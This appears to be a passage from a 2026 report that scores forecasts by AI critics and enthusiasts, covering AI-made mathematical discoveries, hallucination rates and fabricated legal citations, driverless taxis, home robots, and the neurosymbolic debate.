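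Claude supplied major ideas, but a human expert chose the direction, so the work did not have "little or no human involvement".

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes much closer. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem whose input is a list of conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three statements about true-or-false variables holds. The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every possibility takes about 2ⁿ steps for *n* variables, and under the hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to *n* for any algorithm. An algorithm that runs in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ time, where the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, refutes this. If the exponent were √*n*, for example, a problem with 100 variables would take 2¹⁰ steps, or about a thousand, instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The √*n* exponent is only an illustration, not the running time of the new algorithm.

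Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, and both companies published on October 26. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis, so they have lost their support. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The simpler proofs are a good sign for task nine, because a discovery is unlikely to shift a paradigm unless other people understand it.

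People presumably still chose the problem, and they certainly built the model and published the result. But a supervisor who suggests a problem to a student doesn't usually get credit for solving it. Of the three results, this one best supports Brundage's side.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is between the two. The equations describe how a fluid's velocity *u* changes:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*∇²*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

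where *p* is pressure, *ν* is viscosity and *f* is any outside force. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether smooth starting conditions and a smooth force can ever lead to a breakdown. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that they can, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

The amount of human involvement is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a crucial idea came from outside the system. In November he and Alpöge published a stronger result, in which the breakdown happens with no outside force, but that result came from two human experts working with AI. Avigad and colleagues describe the written version of OpenAI's proof as mostly incomprehensible, though the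 Lean version leaves little doubt that the proof is correct.

A strict judge could reject each of the three because it is mathematics or because humans helped, though a lenient judge could reasonably accept the 3-SAT algorithm. Task nine is scored *narrowed* because AI has made discoveries of the required importance in mathematics and computer science, at least one with very little human help, but has not done the same in the sciences that the Nobel Prizes cover.

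### Marcus's objections and the answers to them

In October, Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. Among other things, he wanted to know how the model had used Lean, the proof checker. The model might have written each complete proof before submitting it, or revised it along the way using Lean's feedback.

Within days, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI considered 63% of those fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. That is a high failure rate, but also an impressive achievement, because these were open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly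 $100 to $1,000, so the model's success did not depend on huge spending.

Marcus was right about the rest. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. More than half of the papers came with no Lean code, which suggests that the model didn't always need a formal proof to reach a result, but doesn't show how much OpenAI used Lean in training.

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" on November 22, but he had several objections to how people were interpreting it, the first being that current AI could not have found it alone. He quoted Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who credited Alpöge with making the right choices at the right time. Alpöge's own letter supports this, at least for the early stages. But AI does not always need such guidance to make a major discovery, since a Claude model had found the 3-SAT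 algorithm without it a month earlier. Nobody has tested whether Claude could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge.

He also thought there was little to learn from the proof, which was 250,000 pages long and, as far as he had heard, introduced no new techniques or concepts. By November 25, there was a shorter version of 76,000 lines, or about 1,100 pages at the same number of lines per page. Rubinstein (2026) records a check of this version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

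The complaint about ideas was premature, because Alpöge's letter describes new ones, though other mathematicians hadn't yet absorbed them. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the proof relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright, and took some of its inputs from the Lean code. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

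Marcus's most important objection is that the proof depended on Lean and Mathlib, which have no counterpart in most other fields. He recalls predicting in 2024 that methods based on verification would help more in mathematics than in other fields. So far they have, so that forecast is *still standing*. (Whether a neural network that depends on Lean counts as a success for deep learning is a separate question.)

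The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, drew the opposite lesson from the same proof. He thinks the methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Yudkowsky and Marcus both expect progress where a machine can check the results, but they disagree about how much of the world is like that. Software and chip design have many automatic tests, while a treatment for a disease may take years of trials to evaluate. Williams suggests that we could end up with AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. The Riemann proof can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expected AI to succeed in mathematics.

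Marcus also quoted people who doubted the commercial value of the result, including one who pointed out that it won't help anyone negotiate a contract. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had answered a similar complaint about OpenAI's October results. He knew of no direct practical uses for any of them, but expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. Pure mathematics has usually become useful this way. Task nine is about discoveries and doesn't require them to make money.

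### Litt's bet against autonomous mathematics

In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that AI would not be able to write first-rate papers in number theory by 2030. Litt put up $750 against Besiroglu's $250, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. At those odds, the bet was worth making for Litt only if he thought his chance of winning was above 75%. He expected AI to contribute to such a paper by then, but thought it "quite unlikely that it will be able to produce one on its own".

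Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, set out the terms:

- The papers must be in number theory and as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.
- The AI must work autonomously, with no detailed guidance about the mathematics.
- Running the AI may cost up to $100,000 per paper.
- Litt decides who has won.

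Litt later described the standard as somewhat higher. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him comparing it to the level of the best few papers of 2025. Even so, he wrote in February 2026 that he now expected to lose the bet.

Litt conceded in August, more than three years early. OpenAI had just announced ten new results by its Astra model on long-standing problems. He acknowledged that no AI had yet written a paper that met the criterion, but he expected one very soon.

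Litt said he had been wrong because progress was faster than he had expected and the models didn't need all the skills that a human mathematician uses. In 2025 the models already knew far more mathematics than any person but weren't producing good research, so he assumed they lacked something essential. Some of the missing abilities turned out to be easy to acquire, and the models could compensate for others with what they already did better than people. He had also wrongly imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The models' best work covers what he called "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

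This concession is more informative than most because it separates the result from the reasoning behind the prediction. Marcus might say it supports him, since a system that excels at a small part of mathematics is not general. But Litt had expected failure because the systems lacked those human skills, and that inference didn't hold.

The evidence since August is stronger, though no paper clearly meets every condition. The Riemann proof is in number theory and far exceeds the required quality, but Alpöge guided it. Another paper on the zeta function names Claude as its author and credits it with both the argument and the verification, but a person posed the problem and guided the investigation. The 3-SAT algorithm needed no such guidance, but it is computer science. Some of OpenAI's October papers may well meet every condition, since they cost far less than $100,000 each and Leech and colleagues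 rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal. But OpenAI has published so few of its prompts that it is difficult to confirm the model had no detailed guidance.

Litt conceded the bet, but the prediction itself is scored as *narrowed*. It will probably count as met as soon as someone documents an autonomous number theory paper of this quality.

| Prediction or task | Verdict | Critic's later view |
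|---|---|---|
| Task ten: converting arbitrary published proofs into checkable form | Narrowed | Marcus: approximately none of the ten tasks solved (September 2026) |
| Task nine: Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement | Narrowed | Marcus: AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone (November 2026) |
| Marcus: verification will help more in mathematics than elsewhere (2024) | Still standing (true so far) | The same (November 2026) |
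| Litt: AI won't autonomously write *Annals*-quality number theory papers by 2030 | Narrowed | Conceded the bet (August 2026) |

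## Forecasts checked against systems in use

The wagers on mathematics depend on the best result any AI system has achieved. Other forecasts are about what ordinary products do every day, and the evidence on them comes from court records, taxi fleets and robots on sale.

### Invented facts

Marcus has predicted for years that language models would keep hallucinating. In December 2022, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, he wrote that its fluent hallucinations would still be common and easy to induce. In January 2025 he expected the problem to last through the year, and that December he noted that GPT-5 hadn't solved it. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, had predicted in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025".

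AI systems still hallucinate, but it is hard to say how often because testers count hallucinations in different ways. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a set of difficult factual questions, and the model got slightly more than half of them right. On 88% of the rest, it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know, and this figure was reported as its "hallucination rate". Measured against all the questions, it was wrong about 40% of the time.

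OpenAI published a similar comparison that September, using short questions chosen because an earlier model had got them wrong. Without web search, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. A smaller version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by correct answers would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

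In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argued that this kind of scoring teaches models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never hurts. They proposed deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then gains from answering only if

*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

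which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Models make far more errors on questions chosen to be hard than in everyday use, and search reduces errors a lot. In the retests by Queen and Zou, the best models had almost stopped inventing citations. But models still get some ordinary questions wrong. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voting logistics. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14% of the October answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit says the web version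 gave comparable results. Not all of these errors are hallucinations, since an outdated deadline was once correct, but either kind of error can cause a voter to miss the real deadline.

### Why court cases rise while error rates fall

The best-documented hallucinations are in legal filings. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a database cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves. Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database, tracks court decisions (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), so the total leaves out fake citations that no court noticed.

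The number is still rising. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September 3 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Lawyers are still making the mistake too. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge barred a California attorney from a Massachusetts case and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 in costs over fictitious citations in three filings.

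This is compatible with better models. Let *F* be the number of filings written with AI, *h* the chance that a draft contains an invented case, *c* the chance that the person filing it notices, and *d* the chance that a court catches what is left and says so in a decision. The expected number of recorded cases is

*F* × *h* × (1 − *c*) × *d*

Recorded cases can rise even while the error rate falls. Suppose that people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents, a tenth of the drafts contain a fabrication, and filers and courts each catch half of what reaches them. That gives 250 recorded cases. If the error rate then falls to 2% while use grows tenfold, and complacent filers catch only a quarter while courts still catch half, there are 750 recorded cases. These figures are hypothetical, but use is growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work,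 up from 80% a year earlier. Decisions also come out months after the filings, so some of the errors in this year's count come from last year's models.

Incidents also depend on how easily people can check an answer. The first time Brooks used ChatGPT, its answer included calls to functions that didn't exist in Apple's software, and he found out as soon as he tried to build the program. A made-up legal precedent triggers no such error in a word processor. Brooks expects most of the progress over the next decade to come from mechanisms that constrain language models, such as automatic citation checks.

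Marcus's forecast is *still standing* because models still hallucinate. It is a weak forecast, though, because he didn't say how often they would. Even a model that hallucinated a hundred times less often than GPT-4 would fit it.

### How Brooks scores himself

The forecasts Brooks published on January 1, 2018 are more precise and have dates attached. Every January, he marks the ones that have come due as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, without changing the original wording. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he predicted but depend on people behind the scenes.

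In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks dropped the long tables. He marked seven forecasts with dates from 2026 to 2028 as correct ahead of time, leaving 19 open, none due before 2030.

His notation makes it hard for him to be wrong, because only one of the 18 forecasts in his table on cars has a date *by* which something must happen. In that one, he predicted that a major city would ban human-driven cars from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now says it is in "grave danger".

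Still, caution was a minority position at the time. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars, mostly made by executives around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. Brooks's own forecasts from 2018 were far more accurate.

His forecasts about AI itself have had mixed results. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that thing. This is too generous, because language models are deep learning. He was right that something big would arrive and that researchers had already published the key idea, but no successor to deep learning has appeared. The forecast is *still standing*, with a year left to run.

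Brooks is arguably too hard on himself about another forecast. He expected products by 2025 that could converse using long-term context and without falling into repetitive patterns. He now says he was too optimistic, because language models lack proper memory of past events and don't keep learning. But by April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations. That is cruder than the memory Brooks has in mind, so a score of *narrowed* seems fair.

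### Driverless taxis

Brooks's clearest error was predicting that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years earlier than he had predicted.

Brooks doesn't count it as a miss, because people help the cars. For example, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers get paid to close doors that passengers leave open. He wrote that remote help was believed to be necessary every few miles, but California's figures suggest it is much rarer. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200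 miles. The true rate could be higher if cars also get advice while moving.

An average also doesn't show how a system performs on its worst days. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They were designed to treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes requested confirmation from a person, which a taxi driver wouldn't have needed. They sent so many requests at once that cars blocked intersections while they waited.

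But Brooks didn't mention remote helpers in his 2018 forecast. He also predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and in mid-2026 he agreed to count services with remote operators. If they count here too, his 2032 forecast avoids failing only because of the word "arbitrary", since Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. The forecast barely qualifies as *narrowed*.

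The 50-city forecast looks much safer. Brooks expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, but Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the total at 14 in September. In October, the company opened the service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026), and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported a further expansion two weeks later. Waymo would still have to more than triple its number of cities by the end of 2027 to prove Brooks wrong. He has already marked the forecast as correct, but that is premature by his own rules, so its score here is *still standing*.

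### Teenagers, dishwashers and strange kitchens

In his 2024 conversation with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that AI systems can't learn to drive in 20 hours "like any 17-year old", or learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in one shot like a ten-year-old (quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*).

LeCun's challenge still stands despite Waymo's success. His first point was about how fast a system learns. A teenager who takes twenty hours of lessons at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and they rely on years of earlier driving and simulation. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the teenager has spent 17 years learning how objects move before the first lesson. LeCun would agree, because he thinks machines lack this knowledge. He also asked why we lack "level five"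 cars, which would drive anywhere in any weather, and Brooks says no company claims to have one.

The same is true of the prediction about the dishwasher. The most prominent home robot is NEO, a humanoid made by 1X. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (in Polish) that NEO would reach American homes in late 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that human operators would control it at first. Vargas (2026) describes in *Home robots can already walk* hands that can sense touch and control their force, but thinks the robot still lacks the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require. Dolejš (2026) reports in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* (in Czech) that by November NEO could do only basic chores alone, and that a person guided it through the others by arrangement with the owner.

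In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed research robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data. The robots still made mistakes, though, and they had first trained on data from about a hundred other homes, whereas a ten-year-old needs only one demonstration.

Marcus's kitchen test, part of the 2022 offer to Musk, is harder still. It extends an older challenge from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters a strange house and makes a cup of coffee. Marcus's test requires an AI to be a competent cook, which means finding the pans, working out an unfamiliar stove and noticing when the onions are burning. His prediction that no AI will manage this in 2029 is *still standing*, and nobody seems to have made a serious attempt.

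Brooks's four robot forecasts have also held so far. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be widely available before 2030, and that no product before then would be able to get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter. As of January 2026, he had not seen even a laboratory demonstration of a home robot that could handle a cluttered house and a single step. He also predicted that before 2028 nobody would deploy robots that help elderly people wash and get out of bed, or robots that carry parcels from a van through the front door. Brooks considers the two 2028 forecasts already settled, and says he was too optimistic about how much research there would be on robots for elder care.

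### Why a missing product is weak evidence

Sales can be a poor measure of what a technology can do. In 2025, electric cars made up less than 8.5% of new cars sold in the US, though their share rose to 10.5% in the third quarter because buyers hurried to claim a tax credit before it ended. In Norway, which taxes petrol cars heavily, the share was already 89% in 2024. Electric cars clearly work, and their higher share in Norway doesn't mean they work better there.

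Regulation, safety and demand can also limit the use of robotaxis and home robots. Waymo needed a regulator's approval in August before it could expand into Sacramento and San Diego, and it stopped using freeways for more than two months after safety incidents. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter had no passenger aboard, possibly because the fleet had grown faster than the number of riders. A home robot that worked perfectly could still fail because people thought $20,000 was too much to pay or didn't want a stranger looking through its cameras.

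A product can also look more capable than it is. Someone watching NEO fold a shirt can't tell whether a remote operator is controlling it. Sales figures and the number of cities served are therefore good for checking forecasts about adoption, which most of Brooks's are, but much less so for checking claims about what neural networks can't learn. Records of how often people step in are more useful for checking those claims, but companies publish few of them.

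### Marcus's short-range forecasts

Marcus's seven predictions of December 2022 about GPT-4 were largely accurate. He said it would make foolish errors that were hard to anticipate, reason unreliably, hallucinate, fall short of general intelligence and leave aligning AI with human values unsolved. All of that was true when OpenAI released the model in March 2023. He also expected that within a decade AI would move from simply scaling up language models to combining them with other techniques, and tool use has already taken it a long way in that direction.

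The least accurate prediction was that developers wouldn't be able to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other programs. OpenAI added a feature for this in June 2023, and developers built many products on it. The model could still request the wrong action, so this report scores the prediction as *narrowed*.

Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. The predictions included that no system would do more than four of the ten tasks in the bet with Brundage, that AI would replace less than a tenth of the workforce, and that driverless cars would stay limited to a modest number of cities. Most of these sensible predictions said that something dramatic would not happen within twelve months. If a well-informed reader had given each of the 17 a 95% chance, the expected score would have been about 16. The record therefore shows good judgement about hype, but it doesn't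 show that Marcus knew more than a cautious observer.

Marcus took more risks with 2026, and predicted that he would do less well:

- He expected no AGI in 2026 or 2027, which is holding so far.
- He expected domestic robots to be "all demo and very little product". NEO's limited abilities and remote operators mostly bear this out.
- He predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of an AI bubble. That looks wrong at the moment, since revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected, though fast-growing companies can still be overvalued.
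- He expected more work on world models and neurosymbolic AI, and a growing political backlash, but set no threshold for either.

Gary Marcus's forecasts for 2029 appear in a small play-money market, Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. In March 2026, traders gave a 67% chance that "pure" language models would still hallucinate, a 76% chance that human experts would still far outclass AI in plenty of jobs, and only a 32% chance that tall humanoid home robots would still be demos. The first forecast could be hard to settle because most people now use models that can search the web and run code, which may not count as "pure". None of the forecasts has come due, so they are *still standing*.

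### Compared with people who expected fast progress

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

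Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but even his forecasts for mathematics were too cautious. That August he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

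Marcus was also badly wrong about mathematics. Todd notes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in the field, and that Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, so the challenge is *met*.

*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it scored had overestimated AI, which is nearly the opposite of Todd's conclusion. Todd relied mainly on panels and surveys that asked everyone the same questions about benchmarks, revenue and similar measures. The other review collected notable public claims, such as one that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. It acknowledged that people who make bold claims about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd's method is better for judging forecasters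 as a group, but he expected fast progress himself, and AI has improved fastest on benchmarks.

Todd, like the skeptics, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Marcus's best forecasts were about reliability, robots and jobs, and his worst was about mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Forecasters who extrapolated from benchmarks would have done much better on mathematics, but the same method could easily have led them to expect household robots to be common by now.

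| Prediction | Verdict | Critic's later view |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: language models will keep hallucinating | Still standing (less often, but they do) | The same (September 2026) |
| Brooks: a "next big thing" beyond deep learning will emerge between 2023 and 2027 | Still standing (no successor yet) | Counts language models as a success (2026) |
| Brooks: conversational agents with long-term context by 2025 | Narrowed | Says he was too optimistic (2026) |
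| Brooks: no driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off before 2032 | Narrowed | Says Waymo's need for human help matters (2026) |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Still standing (date not reached) | Already counts it as correct (2026) |
| Brooks: no dexterous hands or robots for almost any home on sale before 2030 | Still standing (date not reached) | Fears even these dates were optimistic for home robots (2026) |
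| Brooks: no robots for elder care or doorstep delivery in use before 2028 | Still standing (date not reached) | Already counts both as correct (2026) |
| LeCun: AI can't learn to drive in 20 hours | Still standing (systems need far more practice) | Still says AI is helpless in the physical world (2026) |
| LeCun: AI can't learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher in one shot | Still standing (robots need far more training) | The same (2026) |
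| Marcus: no AI cook for an arbitrary kitchen in 2029 | Still standing (no qualifying attempt) | Expects home robots to stay mostly demos in 2026 |
| Marcus: seven predictions about GPT-4 (2022) | Six still standing, one narrowed | No later score for the full list |
| Marcus: 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 | Mostly still standing | Counts 16 as correct (2025) |
| Marcus: predictions for 2026 | Mixed (the bubble forecast looks wrong) | Expected to do less well than in 2025 |
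| Marcus: Schmidt's forecast about AI mathematics is "pure fantasy" (2025) | Met | Calls the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis amazing, but credits human guidance and Lean |
| Marcus: predictions for 2029 | Still standing (date not reached) | No score yet |

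## Why people disagree over whether a challenge has been met

Marcus and his opponents mostly agree about what AI systems have done, but they disagree about who was right, partly because people rarely specify what would count as meeting a challenge.

### One score, two descriptions

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI had scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the result might eventually seem comparable to a moon landing. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Marcus and Davis found the result "awfully impressive" but the comparison preposterous, because the two systems had joined a 45-way tie for 27th place in a contest for high-school students.

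Both descriptions fit the score, but people also disagreed about how the companies obtained it. Olympiad graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired its own judges. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its methods before the competition. The choice of judge also mattered in Alexander's image bet, where he counted more passes than outside raters did.

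Google had also given its model a collection of good solutions and some general tips, and neither company revealed the cost per problem. A verdict can depend on cost alone. For example, o3 beat the average person on Chollet's original puzzles only at the more expensive of its two settings. A verdict can also depend on whether human help is allowed, as with Alpöge's guidance of the Riemann proof.

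The Olympiad problems were new, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Familiar questions can make a system look much more capable than it is. For example, o1-preview did far worse on block-stacking problems once researchers renamed the terms.

People also disagree over whether to score what a critic wrote or what the critic meant. Reasoning models refute the wording of Kambhampati's claim about planning more clearly than they refute what his group had in mind. Wording can also favor the critic, as with Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis, which holds up mainly because it contains the word "arbitrary". It seems fairest to score the wording, because anyone can reinterpret an intention afterwards, and to discuss separately whether the intended claim held up.

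### The arithmetic of repeated tries

The choice that probably causes the most disagreement is between succeeding once and succeeding reliably. Suppose a system gets each try right with probability *p*, and the tries are independent. In *n* tries, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ and every time with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten tries, this gives:

| Success rate per try | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
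|---|---|---|
| 7% | 52% | Effectively zero |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 90% | Effectively 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Effectively 100% | 90% |

An image generator with a 30% success rate can draw a horse riding an astronaut, but not reliably. If it makes ten pictures and three are right, an enthusiast posts one of those three and a critic posts one of the failures.

In ten tries, an enthusiast looking for a success and a critic looking for a failure will each probably find one if the success rate is between about 7% and 93%. A generator whose success rate rose from 10% to 90% would be much more useful, but the enthusiast could still say "it can do it" and the critic "it isn't reliable".

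Under the terms of Alexander's bet, an image generator had to show only that it could produce the right picture, not that it could do so reliably. With ten tries at each prompt, a generator that got only one picture in 15 right would have had an even chance of winning.

Real tries aren't independent, though. When Chen tested DALL-E 3 on those prompts, 11 of its 50 pictures were correct, or 22%. If every picture had the same 22% chance of being correct, each prompt would have a 92% chance of passing, and DALL-E 3 should have passed four or five of them. It passed two, because nine of the correct pictures were of the cat in the top hat. Extra tries help an erratic system but do little for one that can't manage a particular thing at all. A success rate for each prompt would therefore be more informative than the best or worst picture.

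People also disagree because successes can be picked out more easily in some fields than in others. If a model's proofs are right 30% of the time, a mathematician can submit ten to Lean and discard the ones it rejects, which in effect raises the success rate to 97%. This doesn't work for taxi rides, because a crash can hurt the passenger before anyone can discard the failed attempt. Enthusiasts tend to cite mathematics and programming, while critics tend to cite driving and medicine, so each side is often right about its own examples.

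### Who gets credit for the tools

People also disagree about whose theory the use of tools such as Lean supports. Marcus is sure it supports his, because he counts a language model that runs code as the kind of hybrid he recommended in 2018. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he pointed out that OpenAI had been connecting its models to a Python interpreter since 2023, and cited a hard exam on which xAI's Grok 4 did much better with tools than without. In May 2026, he called the laboratories' use of such tools "absolute vindication" of what he had been arguing for 30 years (Marcus, 2026).

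The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks the credit belongs to the connectionists, who explain thinking in terms of neural networks. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), he traces the idea to work they published 40 years ago. They thought that people were good at recognizing patterns but not naturally good at logic, and that people get around this by writing symbols down, which turns a hard problem into a series of easy steps, as in long multiplication. With practice, people learn to do some of the steps in their heads. On this view, when a model writes a program, the intelligence is in the model, just as it is in a student who works with a pencil.

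Lampinen's best evidence comes from the Olympiad. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system searched for proofs in Lean, after people had translated the problems for it, and scored 28 points. The 2025 systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language and scored 35. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access, in an announcement reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Willison (2025) added two days later that Google's model hadn't used Lean either.

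This is weaker support than it seems. The systems were a year apart, so general progress could explain the improvement, and the companies may have used symbolic verifiers in training, as The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols, reasoning* points out. But it does show that a finished model can reason through very hard mathematics without help from a symbolic program.

People disagree partly because neurosymbolic AI has no agreed definition. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* calls the definition "blurry". Even Belle and Marcus leave open, in a footnote, whether a Python interpreter counts in quite the same way as a SAT solver, a program built to solve logic problems.

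Each side can describe the same system in its own terms, so it is more useful to look at what they predicted beforehand. In December 2018, Marcus wrote in Nautilus that deep learning would probably handle much of perception, while symbols would play a vital role in reasoning about abstract knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton wanted no symbols at all. In 2015 he compared them to the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists once wrongly believed carried light. In 2018 he said that building hybrid systems was like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of just making an electric car.

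By 2022 the argument had become more precise. Browning and LeCun, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, argued that neural networks could learn to manipulate symbols from examples, and that a built-in symbolic module would only hinder them. Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, accepted that some system might learn this. But he thought, with some caveats, that current deep-learning systems couldn't do so reliably, however well trained. His evidence included Google's Minerva model, which still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers.

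| Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hinton (2015–2018): AI should do without symbolic programs, even in hybrids | Wrong in practice, since leading models run code and use proof checkers |
| Marcus (2018): AI will need symbolic tools as well as neural networks | Mostly right, though models can do a lot without them |
| Marcus (2018): networks will mostly do the perceiving and symbols much of the reasoning | Mostly wrong, since networks now find the arguments while tools calculate and check |
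| Browning and LeCun (2022): networks can learn to manipulate symbols | Right, though they still make mistakes |
| Marcus (2022): current deep-learning systems can't reliably learn to do so | Fair about the models of 2022, but much less so about their successors |

The last result depends on how much the successors differ from earlier models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved long sums and hard planning problems without tools, and both are still neural networks that produce text token by token. But Marcus said new ideas would be necessary, and training models to reason is arguably one.

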